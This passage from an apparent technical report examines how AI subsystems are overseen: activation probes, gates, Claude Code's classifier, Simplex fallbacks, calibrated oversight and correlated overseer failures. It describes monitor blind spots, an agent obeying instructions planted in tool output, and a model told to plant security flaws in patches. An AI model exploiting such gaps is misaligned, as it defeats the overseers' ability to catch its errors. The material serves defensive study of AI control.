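The averaging probe failed on long prompts because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The improved probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Running it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods. They used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though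 the error bars were wide.

Earlier studies also support using probes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which probes on a 27-billion-parameter model outperformed several separate language models used as monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first filter to decide which cases a larger model should examine. An overseer of several subsystems could use probes this way, but it would need to train one for each different model, because the same activation value means different things in different networks.

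#### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

Gao's results show how a probe can look accurate and still be useless as an alarm. In one test, an AI agent read tool output containing a planted instruction, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Given a random harmful run and a random harmless run, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 92% of the time. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. The threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all the harmless cases, so a few harmless cases with very high scores can push it above the scores of the harmful ones.

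The test was small, two cases short of the minimum that Gao had set in advance, and it covered one model and one kind of attack. On a different benchmark, for detecting high-stakes requests, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at the same 5% setting. So probes can help a good deal, but an operator can't work out how many mistakes the alarm will catch from the ranking figure that papers usually report.

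Repeated checks make the threshold harder to set. If a probe has a 5% false alarm rate on each step and a harmless task has ten steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. The shop would therefore have to set its threshold using the false alarm rate for whole tasks. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 5%, it would need scores from at least 59 independent harmless tasks, even if it set the threshold at the highest of those scores. With 58 or fewer, there is a greater than 5% chance that they all fall below the score that 5% of harmless tasks exceed.

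Gao also points out that a model's activations follow entirely from its inputs and weights, so a reader with unlimited computing power, the full inputs and a copy of the model could work out everything they contain. Probes are useful because real overseers are limited and the model has already done the computation. But a probe can find only differences that exist in the activations. If the code writer's activations are the same when it reverses a date comparison as when it gets one right, no probe can tell the two apart. The Gemini probes learned to recognise harmful requests from users, not a subsystem's own mistakes.

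### Power and temperature

Power and temperature sensors show whether a processor is working and roughly how hard. As an illustration, a 4-byte power reading taken 1,000 times a second produces only 4 KB of data a second. The readings are probably most useful when compared with the port log. If the log shows no task for the shop's planner since midnight but the planner's accelerator is drawing full power, either something is running that nobody asked for or the log is incomplete.

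The overseer can learn almost nothing from these readings about whether the work is correct. A query with the date comparison reversed takes about as much energy to write as the correct one. An unusual reading can also have an innocent cause, such as a long document or a failing fan. Temperature changes slowly, so temperature readings may not show a short burst of activity. *3D Guard-Layer* proposes this kind of monitoring but offers no evidence of how well it works. Hardware readings seem better suited to checking that the other signals are complete than to judging individual actions.

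### Summaries

An overseer with several subsystems may receive more text than it can read carefully, and the obvious remedy is to shorten it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor for multi-agent systems, called SupervisorAgent, that does this while the agents work. Its purpose is to save tokens and correct errors, so it changes what the agents read instead of guarding against harm. A simple filter without a language model first decides whether a step needs attention:

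1. If the step produced an explicit error, the supervisor looks for the cause and suggests a fix or orders a check.
2. If the agent keeps making the same tool call, or has completed a set number of steps (eight in the main test), the supervisor considers whether a quicker method exists.
3. If a tool returned more than 3,000 characters, the supervisor replaces the text with a shorter version.

The supervisor also condenses the final reports that agents send to their manager. All other steps pass without review. When the supervisor intervenes, it sees the overall task, the agent's own task, a record of the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. When it judges efficiency, it also sees a record of what all the agents have done.

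On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the supervised system used 29.68% fewer tokens on average, even counting the supervisor's own. It answered 50.91% of the questions correctly, the same as without supervision. Much of the reduction in tokens came from shortening long texts. When Lin and colleagues switched that function off, the reduction fell to about 16%. The average task took 321 seconds with supervision and 234 without, and the shortening caused nearly all of the delay.

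Lin and colleagues attribute small drops in accuracy on other benchmarks to excessive compression, which removed some details. On the reading test DROP, for example, the score fell from 81.08 to 79.80. They warn that in another agent framework, where single texts exceeded 200,000 characters, the supervisor may omit or invent critical details. Overall, they think the benefits outweigh this loss. They also found that apparent clutter, such as a web page's formatting code or a sign that a text had been cut off, helped the agents decide what to do next.

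One of their examples shows how hard such a loss would be to notice. The supervisor shortened a search agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the short version included a section confirming its own accuracy. A reader with only the summary cannot check that section. Lin and colleagues did keep a quotation and the source's web address, which at least makes a check possible. The shop could also allow checks by storing every original at the port and letting the overseer request it.

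The filter matters as much as the summary. The reversed query is short and runs without an error, so SupervisorAgent would most likely pass it without review. That is reasonable for a system designed to save tokens, but an overseer that copied the design would miss the kind of mistake the shop has to worry about.

A company that buys its models from outside may also get only summaries of their written reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Anthropic can return raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in a console but not through its programming interface. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A company that rents its subsystems could therefore see much less of what they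 are doing than their developers can.

### Subsystems that do not work in language

Suppose the shop adds a vision subsystem that inspects photographs of returned goods and a robot arm that puts them back on the shelves. The vision model turns an image into numbers and then into a label such as "undamaged". The arm's controller turns camera and joint readings into motor commands, perhaps hundreds of times a second. Neither produces anything a language model could judge directly, so the overseer needs a translation, such as a caption for each photograph or a sentence describing each movement.

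The translator can also fail. If a caption omits a crack in a returned vase, the overseer will approve the refund however good its judgement is. If the translator invents a crack, the overseer will raise a false alarm. The overseer cannot tell from the caption alone whether the subsystem or the translator made the mistake. A translator built on the same vision model as the subsystem would probably overlook the same cracks.

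An overseer that can process images could examine the photographs itself instead of relying on the translator, but this would take more bandwidth. A single uncompressed photograph is easy to send, but uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second amounts to about 187 MB a second, nearly three times the full activations in the earlier example. Compression greatly reduces this but can remove fine details, including small cracks. The robot arm is easier to oversee in one respect, because a fixed rule can compare its speed or force with a limit without any translation. Such a rule would stop a dangerous movement but would not detect that the arm had put the vase on the wrong shelf.

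The closest experimental evidence concerns language models that reason in numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) gave such models pairs of questions that differed only in whether they contained a hint, and tested whether monitors could detect when a model relied on the hint. Monitors trained on translations of the hidden reasoning into words did as well as a probe on mathematics problems, but not on general question answering. On unfamiliar data, performance largely held up for mathematics but fell for question answering. A translator that works well on one kind of task may therefore do badly on another, so the shop would have to test its captions on cracked vases as well as on the photographs it used to build the system.

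## From the overseer's verdict to an intervention

A verdict protects the shop only if something acts on it in time. A gate ensures this by holding each command until the verdict arrives, but a later review starts only after the command has run.

### Gates and later reviews

A later review can be relied on to prevent harm only if:

review interval + inference time + time to act < time to irreversible harm

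Suppose the shop pays refunds by bank transfer, and a transfer becomes final after 20 seconds. The overseer reads new log entries every 60 seconds, takes 5 seconds to reach a verdict and needs 1 second to cancel a payment. If a transfer starts just after a review, the cancellation comes 66 seconds later, after the money has gone. The overseer can cancel in time only if a review begins within 14 seconds of the transfer's start, which happens about 23% of the time if transfers start at random moments. The transfer therefore needs a gate. Reading the log continuously would cut the delay to 6 seconds, which is fast enough to stop the transfer but not a deletion that takes half a second.

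A gate delays every action, including harmless ones, by at least 5 seconds. It also relies on less evidence than a later review, which can include what happened next, such as complaints from customers who can no longer log in.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has used a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its own coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion and send suspicious cases to people. That is soon enough to restore a deleted file, but too late to recall a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend combining permission gates when an agent acts, diagnostics afterwards and tamper-evident logs throughout.

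### A gate in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate in its auto mode, where a second model called the classifier reviews some actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip this check, because reading changes nothing and version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier. The shop could divide its actions the same way, letting the database agent search accounts freely but holding every deletion for review.

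When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

In Claude Code, the main agent can also give tasks to subagents. A subagent receives these instructions in the same form as a user's request, so a classifier that monitored only the subagent would classify every task as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over a task and again when the subagent returns its results, though the second check can only add a warning. In the shop, the overseer would likewise have to check the planner's instruction to the code writer against the manager's request.

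Referring an action to a person, the third possible verdict in the shop, works only if the person reads it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

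Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own files. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. For the shop, the decline over a session is probably the more useful finding, because it suggests the overseer should refer only a few cases to people.

### The Simplex architecture

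Blocking an action is enough when the system can safely wait. A robot that needs a new motor command every few milliseconds cannot, so something else has to supply the command. The Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, provides a second controller for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, computes a command. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
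2. A safety monitor checks whether a much simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety from its current state.
3. If it could, a switch passes the complex controller's command to the motors.
4. If the system is about to leave the recoverable region, the switch uses the simple controller's command instead.
5. Once the system is well inside the region again, the switch returns control to the complex controller.

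*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safety argument does not require the two controllers to have equivalent functions. A trusted controller that can only stop a vehicle may be sufficient.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two versions of this architecture that Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built for systems with neural networks. In both, a hypervisor divides one chip into two virtual machines. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller. Only the second virtual machine can send commands to the motors.

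#### A pendulum and a rover

The first version balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The monitor combines them into an instability index:

index = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Nesti and colleagues derived the matrix *P* from the pendulum's equations so that the trusted controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor checks the index every 2 milliseconds and switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1. It switches back only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the controllers from alternating rapidly. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the neural network began to lose control, the trusted controller restored the balance, and the network took over again.

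The system sends a command to the motor every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, including the network's computation and communication in both directions, so it only just met the deadline. The monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch controllers if the network is late.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the safety argument. One bad command could carry the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. The monitor would have to predict the next state to rule this out. They omitted that prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never arose in their experiments.

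In the second version, a rover drives along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor uses distance readings from LiDAR, a laser scanner, to define three zones around the rover. In the outer two zones, the trusted controller limits the speed to 1.5 and 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between LiDAR readings. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time before starting to brake, so the zones must be large enough to allow for that distance.

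Communication between the virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 measurements. The researchers also doubled the network's speed commands to test the monitor. The trusted controller reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

The neural network steers using the same LiDAR distances as the monitor, so a faulty reading could cause errors in both. The rover uses its camera only to recognise a printed code at the end of the course. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that plain redundancy leaves learned components open to faults that affect them at the same time, and it favours backups with different algorithms or sensors. The rover's trusted controller uses a different algorithm but the same sensor.

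These experiments tested a monitor, a switch and a fallback on real machines, each with one complex controller. They did not involve language models, and the monitor could measure directly, as a distance or an angle, how close the system was to danger.

### Fallbacks for planners and code writers

No equivalent of the instability index exists for a half-finished plan. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically lack both a certified region of safe operation and a verified fallback. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes the failures of AI agents to errors in probabilistic reasoning and breaches of protocol, rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors, and considers adapting Simplex to such agents an open question.

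A monitor doesn't need to understand how the complex controller works, and a variant of Simplex called Black-Box Simplex covers controllers whose internals are unavailable. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes this variant and uses the same separation between monitor and controller to evaluate language models' advice on industrial processes, but its evaluator does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its gate for changes to cloud infrastructure can enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic.

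An obvious fallback for the shop's database agent would be to mark accounts as closed and delete them after 30 days, which would give a later review time to find the reversed date comparison. The code writer could fall back on a library of queries that engineers have already tested, with blanks for the dates. This would avoid the reversed comparison but could not handle requests that nobody anticipated.

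The planner is harder to replace. A fixed checklist could handle common requests, and the system could pass the others to a person. But if the overseer stops the planner halfway through a task, the shop may have deleted accounts without telling their owners, and no simple controller can work out how to finish an arbitrary plan. The designers could reduce the problem by having the planner order its steps so that stopping after any of them leaves the shop in an acceptable state, though some tasks have no such order.

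### Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more harmful actions but stops more harmless ones. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not add any.

| | False alarm rate (10,000 ordinary actions) | Miss rate (52 real actions that exceeded the user's request) |
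|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to 40 but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reversed query could pass the same way, because the manager did ask for a deletion.

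Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust this trade automatically. They use conformal methods, which tune a setting from observed errors to keep the error rate near a chosen target. The agent proposes several actions, each with a usefulness score *U*, and one of them is always a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Overseers score every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, and the system selects the action with the highest value of:

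*U* − λΔ

The weight λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. It is not itself an alarm threshold, but it works like one when the choice is between one action and the fallback: the action goes ahead if its extra usefulness is greater than λΔ. A more useful action can therefore proceed despite greater concern. After each action, the system observes a loss, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one in the simplest case, and updates the weight:

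new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the target rate of harmful actions and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target rate of one in 20.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* the weight above which the system always chooses the fallback. After *n* actions, Overman and Bayati prove that:

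average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / *n*

For example, if λ₀ = 0, λ* = 3 and the target and step size are the same as before, the limit is 16% for the first 100 actions and 6.1% for the first 1,000. If the shop learned about each mistake up to 50 actions late, the limit for the first 1,000 would rise to 11.1%. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chose.

The proof assumes that the fallback never causes a loss and that the system eventually observes the losses from other actions. The shop would need a way to discover wrong deletions that doesn't rely on the overseer that missed them. The proof also requires the overseers to score every other action differently from the fallback. If they give the reversed query the same scores as doing nothing, Δ is zero and no value of λ can stop the query.

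#### Results on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch. With 50% probability, the researchers told it to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, and the minimal patch was the fallback.

| Setting | Selected patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
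|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely matched its targets, including in a separate test with a single overseer, though using more overseers made it more precise. When the share of tasks with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80%, the method stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target, while an adaptive majority vote went well above the target.

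Meeting the target is only weak evidence that the overseers could recognise the flawed patches. Ignoring the overseers and choosing the thorough patch in a random 9% of cases, and the minimal patch in the rest, would also select a flawed patch 5% of the time on average. This random method would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the calibrated system, a difference of two or three problems out of 300. The calibration controlled the rate of harm mainly by using the fallback more often.

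The results were better on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games with labelled ethical violations. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's average reward. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2%, and Overman and Bayati attribute the excess to the runs being only 100 steps long.

They also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It controls an average, so losing the whole customer database could count as one bad action among thousands. The shop could use the method to decide which refund requests to hold, but would need a fixed rule against deleting the database.

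### When the overseer fails

If every action depends on one overseer, its failure affects every subsystem. The gate should therefore be a separate program with a time limit and a default action for when no verdict arrives. Otherwise, a command could wait indefinitely if the overseer crashes or has a long queue of requests.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if a server check returns no verdict on it, for example because the check timed out. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends requests to the classifier itself. A classifier can also fail when its model is unavailable or, as Anthropic's list of error messages shows, when the session record is too long for its context window.

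Blocking is the right default for most coding tasks, but it would be dangerous for the pendulum, which falls if its motor stops receiving commands. The rover can stop safely only because it is in an empty corridor. The table lists suggested defaults for some tasks the shop might have.

| Task | Default without a verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for unused accounts | Continue and record the search | It changes nothing |
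| Deleting accounts | Wait | A delay does little harm |
| Warning customers about a dangerous product | Send a message approved in advance | Waiting could cause injuries |
| Moving a vase with a robot arm | Put the vase down slowly, then stop | Cutting the power could drop it |
| Cooling a food warehouse | Let a thermostat take over | Stopping would spoil the food |

A default that often blocks harmless work can also lead people to switch the gate off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. If the shop instead allowed every action during an outage, it would lose its protection whenever the overseer became too busy.

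These defaults don't help when the overseer returns a wrong verdict on time, because the gate cannot detect the error. Fixed limits can contain some of the damage. For example, the shop's gate could refuse to delete more than 500 accounts a day without a person's approval, whatever the overseer concluded. Similarly, in Claude Code, a user's rules forbidding an action apply in every permission mode.

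*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no single layer of enforcement can make language model agents safe, however well engineers design it. The paper argues that nobody can list every possible failure in advance, and it cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The benchmark shows that the agents were unsafe, but it doesn't test whether one good gate could contain them. The argument about unknown failures is more convincing, and it applies directly to a design that relies on one overseer's verdict.

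### Off-switches built into the chip

The last resort is to stop the processor itself. In Guillotine, the hypervisor can cut power to a subsystem's cores. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Every block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as a dead man's switch:

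1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use.
3. The authority returns a licence for that number, signed with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

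A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. If the blocks are spread across the chip, someone trying to bypass them would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

Petrie designed the system to prevent the unauthorised use of chips, especially stolen ones that nobody can reach with an "off" signal. It would be much too slow to stop a bad action in the shop. He assumes two licences a day in his calculations, and suggests making licences valid for days so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips. If the overseer refused to renew a licence, the subsystem might therefore take hours or days to stop. It could take even longer if the chip were idle, because the chip's allowance falls with each operation and not with time. Shorter licences would stop the subsystem sooner, but then even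 a brief network failure could halt it. To stop a subsystem within seconds, the shop would do better to close the subsystem's port or cut its power.

The secret key is another single point of failure. If the overseer held the only copy and its machine were destroyed, all the subsystems would eventually stop, and nobody could restart them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key.

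## Calculating the chance that overseer and subsystem fail together

A wrong action gets through the gate only when the subsystem and the overseer fail on the same case. Let *p* be the chance that the subsystem gets a case wrong and *q* the chance that the overseer misjudges it. If the two failures are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, both occur with probability *pq*. With *p* = 2% and *q* = 5%, that is 0.1%, or 10 cases in 10,000.

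The correlation *r* measures how far the failures depart from independence. It is the difference between the actual chance of joint failure and *pq*, divided by a scaling factor that depends on *p* and *q*. Rearranging that definition gives:

joint failure = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

In this example the square root is about 3.05%, roughly 30 times *pq*, so even a small correlation soon matters more than the product.

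| Correlation *r* | Joint failures in 10,000 cases | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (0.10%) | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 71 (0.71%) | 36% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 163 (1.63%) | 81% | 3.4% |

The overseer misjudges 500 cases in every row, so a test of its overall accuracy would give 95% each time. But it catches 19 out of 20 subsystem errors in the first row and fewer than one in five in the last. The same overseer could have a low miss rate with one subsystem and a high one with another.

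The correlation in this example can't reach 1, because the subsystem fails in 200 cases and the overseer in 500. Its maximum is about 0.62, when the overseer misses every error the subsystem makes, so a correlation of 0.5 is close to the worst possible.

### Why hard cases cause joint failures

Two systems can fail together even if separate teams build them and they never exchange a message. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why for N-version programming, a method in which separate teams write several programs for the same task and the system uses the majority's answer. They imagined a large population of programmers who each write a version, and let θ be the proportion of those versions that fail on a given input. Hard inputs have a high θ. For two versions chosen at random, the argument goes as follows:

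1. On a given input, each version fails with probability θ. The versions were chosen separately, so both fail with probability θ².
2. Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ².
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much it varies.

joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. It therefore holds only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

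Suppose that two versions each have a 1% chance of failing on 95% of cases and a 50% chance on the other 5%, the hard cases. The mean chance of failure is 3.45%, so if their failures were uncorrelated, both would fail on about 0.12% of cases. The actual chance of joint failure is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5², or about 1.26%, which is 10.6 times as high. The hard cases account for 99% of it. If one version fails, the chance that the other does too is about 37%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.34.

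Program versions that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a distribution in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and at most 10% of versions fail on any one input. With this distribution, a majority vote among five versions reduces failures about 100-fold, whereas assuming independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Eckhardt and Lee considered a distribution of this shape reasonable but had no data to confirm it. They also showed that if more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

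An overseer has a different job from the subsystem, so different cases may be hard for it. In the formula, the product of the two mean failure rates then replaces the squared mean, and the covariance of the two failure chances replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose the overseer in the example also has a 50% failure chance on 5% of cases, but none of them are the subsystem's hard cases. The chance that both fail then falls to 0.06%, half what it would be if they failed independently. The shop might therefore do better with an overseer that makes slightly more mistakes overall but rarely makes them on reversed date comparisons.

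### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

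Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

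Knight and Leveson's programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their chosen confidence level.

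About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic but can differ when the computer rounds. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry.

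#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance test too small and the problem too simple to allow much diversity. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules that isolate the teams and control their communication, and explicit requirements that promote diversity. The critics also pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

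In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published a test of whether their programs failed independently. They argued too that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own specification had left those choices to the programmers.

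Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The study used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics took part. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. This result counters the claim that better practice would make failures independent, but it doesn't show whether stricter development would at least reduce the correlation. Knight and Leveson noted that nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment.

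Neither side's results show that using several versions is pointless. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the failures were dependent for the one problem they tested, and that N-version systems may therefore be less reliable than the theory predicts.

#### A repeat with AI coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. It varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 configurations produced a program that passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

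Majority voting still helped, but far less than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest. Across the million inputs, the agents' single programs failed on an average of 387, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed on fewer than one input.

These experiments compared programs that did the same job, whereas an overseer reads a database query rather than writing it, and may notice a mistake that it would have made itself. The results are evidence that separate development does not guarantee independence, but we can't take the value of *r* for the shop from them.

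### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety equipment have dealt with joint failures since at least the 1970s. Their most common method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides. The model divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to common causes. The beta factor β is the common part's share of the total:

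β = common-cause failure rate / total failure rate

Suppose a plant has two identical pressure sensors, and either one can trigger a shutdown. Their failures stay hidden until a test, which takes place at intervals of τ. The average chance that both sensors have failed when the plant needs them is approximately:

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

If each sensor has about a 2% chance of failing between tests, λτ is 0.02. With no common causes, the result is 0.013%. With β at 5%, it is 0.062%, and common causes account for about 80% of that. More reliable sensors would help, but adding a third identical sensor would barely reduce the risk, because in this model a common cause disables every sensor at once.

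Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is a shared property that exposes several components to the root cause. In the shop, the root cause might be a programming manual that explains date comparisons wrongly, and the coupling factor would be that both the code writer and the overseer were trained on it. Other coupling factors include shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. Using separate processors removes some of these factors, but not the shared training text.

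A common cause also differs from a cascade, in which one failure produces the next. A cascade occurs if the planner misreads the manager's request and the code writer then faithfully follows the planner's instructions. The distinction matters for repairs because a check between the planner and code writer can interrupt a cascade but may not help with a misconception they share.

Engineers can estimate β from past failures, expert judgement or a checklist. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that some questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Nobody appears to have established comparable values for an overseer and a subsystem that are both language models,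 and using the hardware range could make the shop look much safer than it is.

#### A calculation for three voting models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapted the beta factor to language models that differ in reliability. They take the failure probability of the strongest model and attribute a fraction γ of it to a shared cause. The remaining failures are independent. Applied to the shop's two failure rates, with *c* = γ × 2%, this gives:

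joint failure = *c* + (*p* − *c*)(*q* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If γ is 10%, the top of the range for sensors, the chance of joint failure is 0.29% and about 14% of the subsystem's errors get past the overseer. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06. A correlation of 0.2 would require γ to be about a third.

Tunctürk and colleagues studied a system that looks up the official hazard statements for chemicals. Three models read the same saved web page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority report. The combination rule, or voter, can itself fail:

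system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*) × Φ

Here *v* is the chance that the voter fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two of the models fail. Adding more models cannot make the system fail less often than the voter. A gate in the shop limits reliability in the same way, because an overseer's correct verdict is useless if the gate's software does not act on it.

The researchers submitted nine chemicals to each model ten times. The table gives their estimated ranges for the failure probability, with *v* at 0.1% for the vote. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions and do not include sampling error.

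| | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' separate results | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1.2–5.0% |

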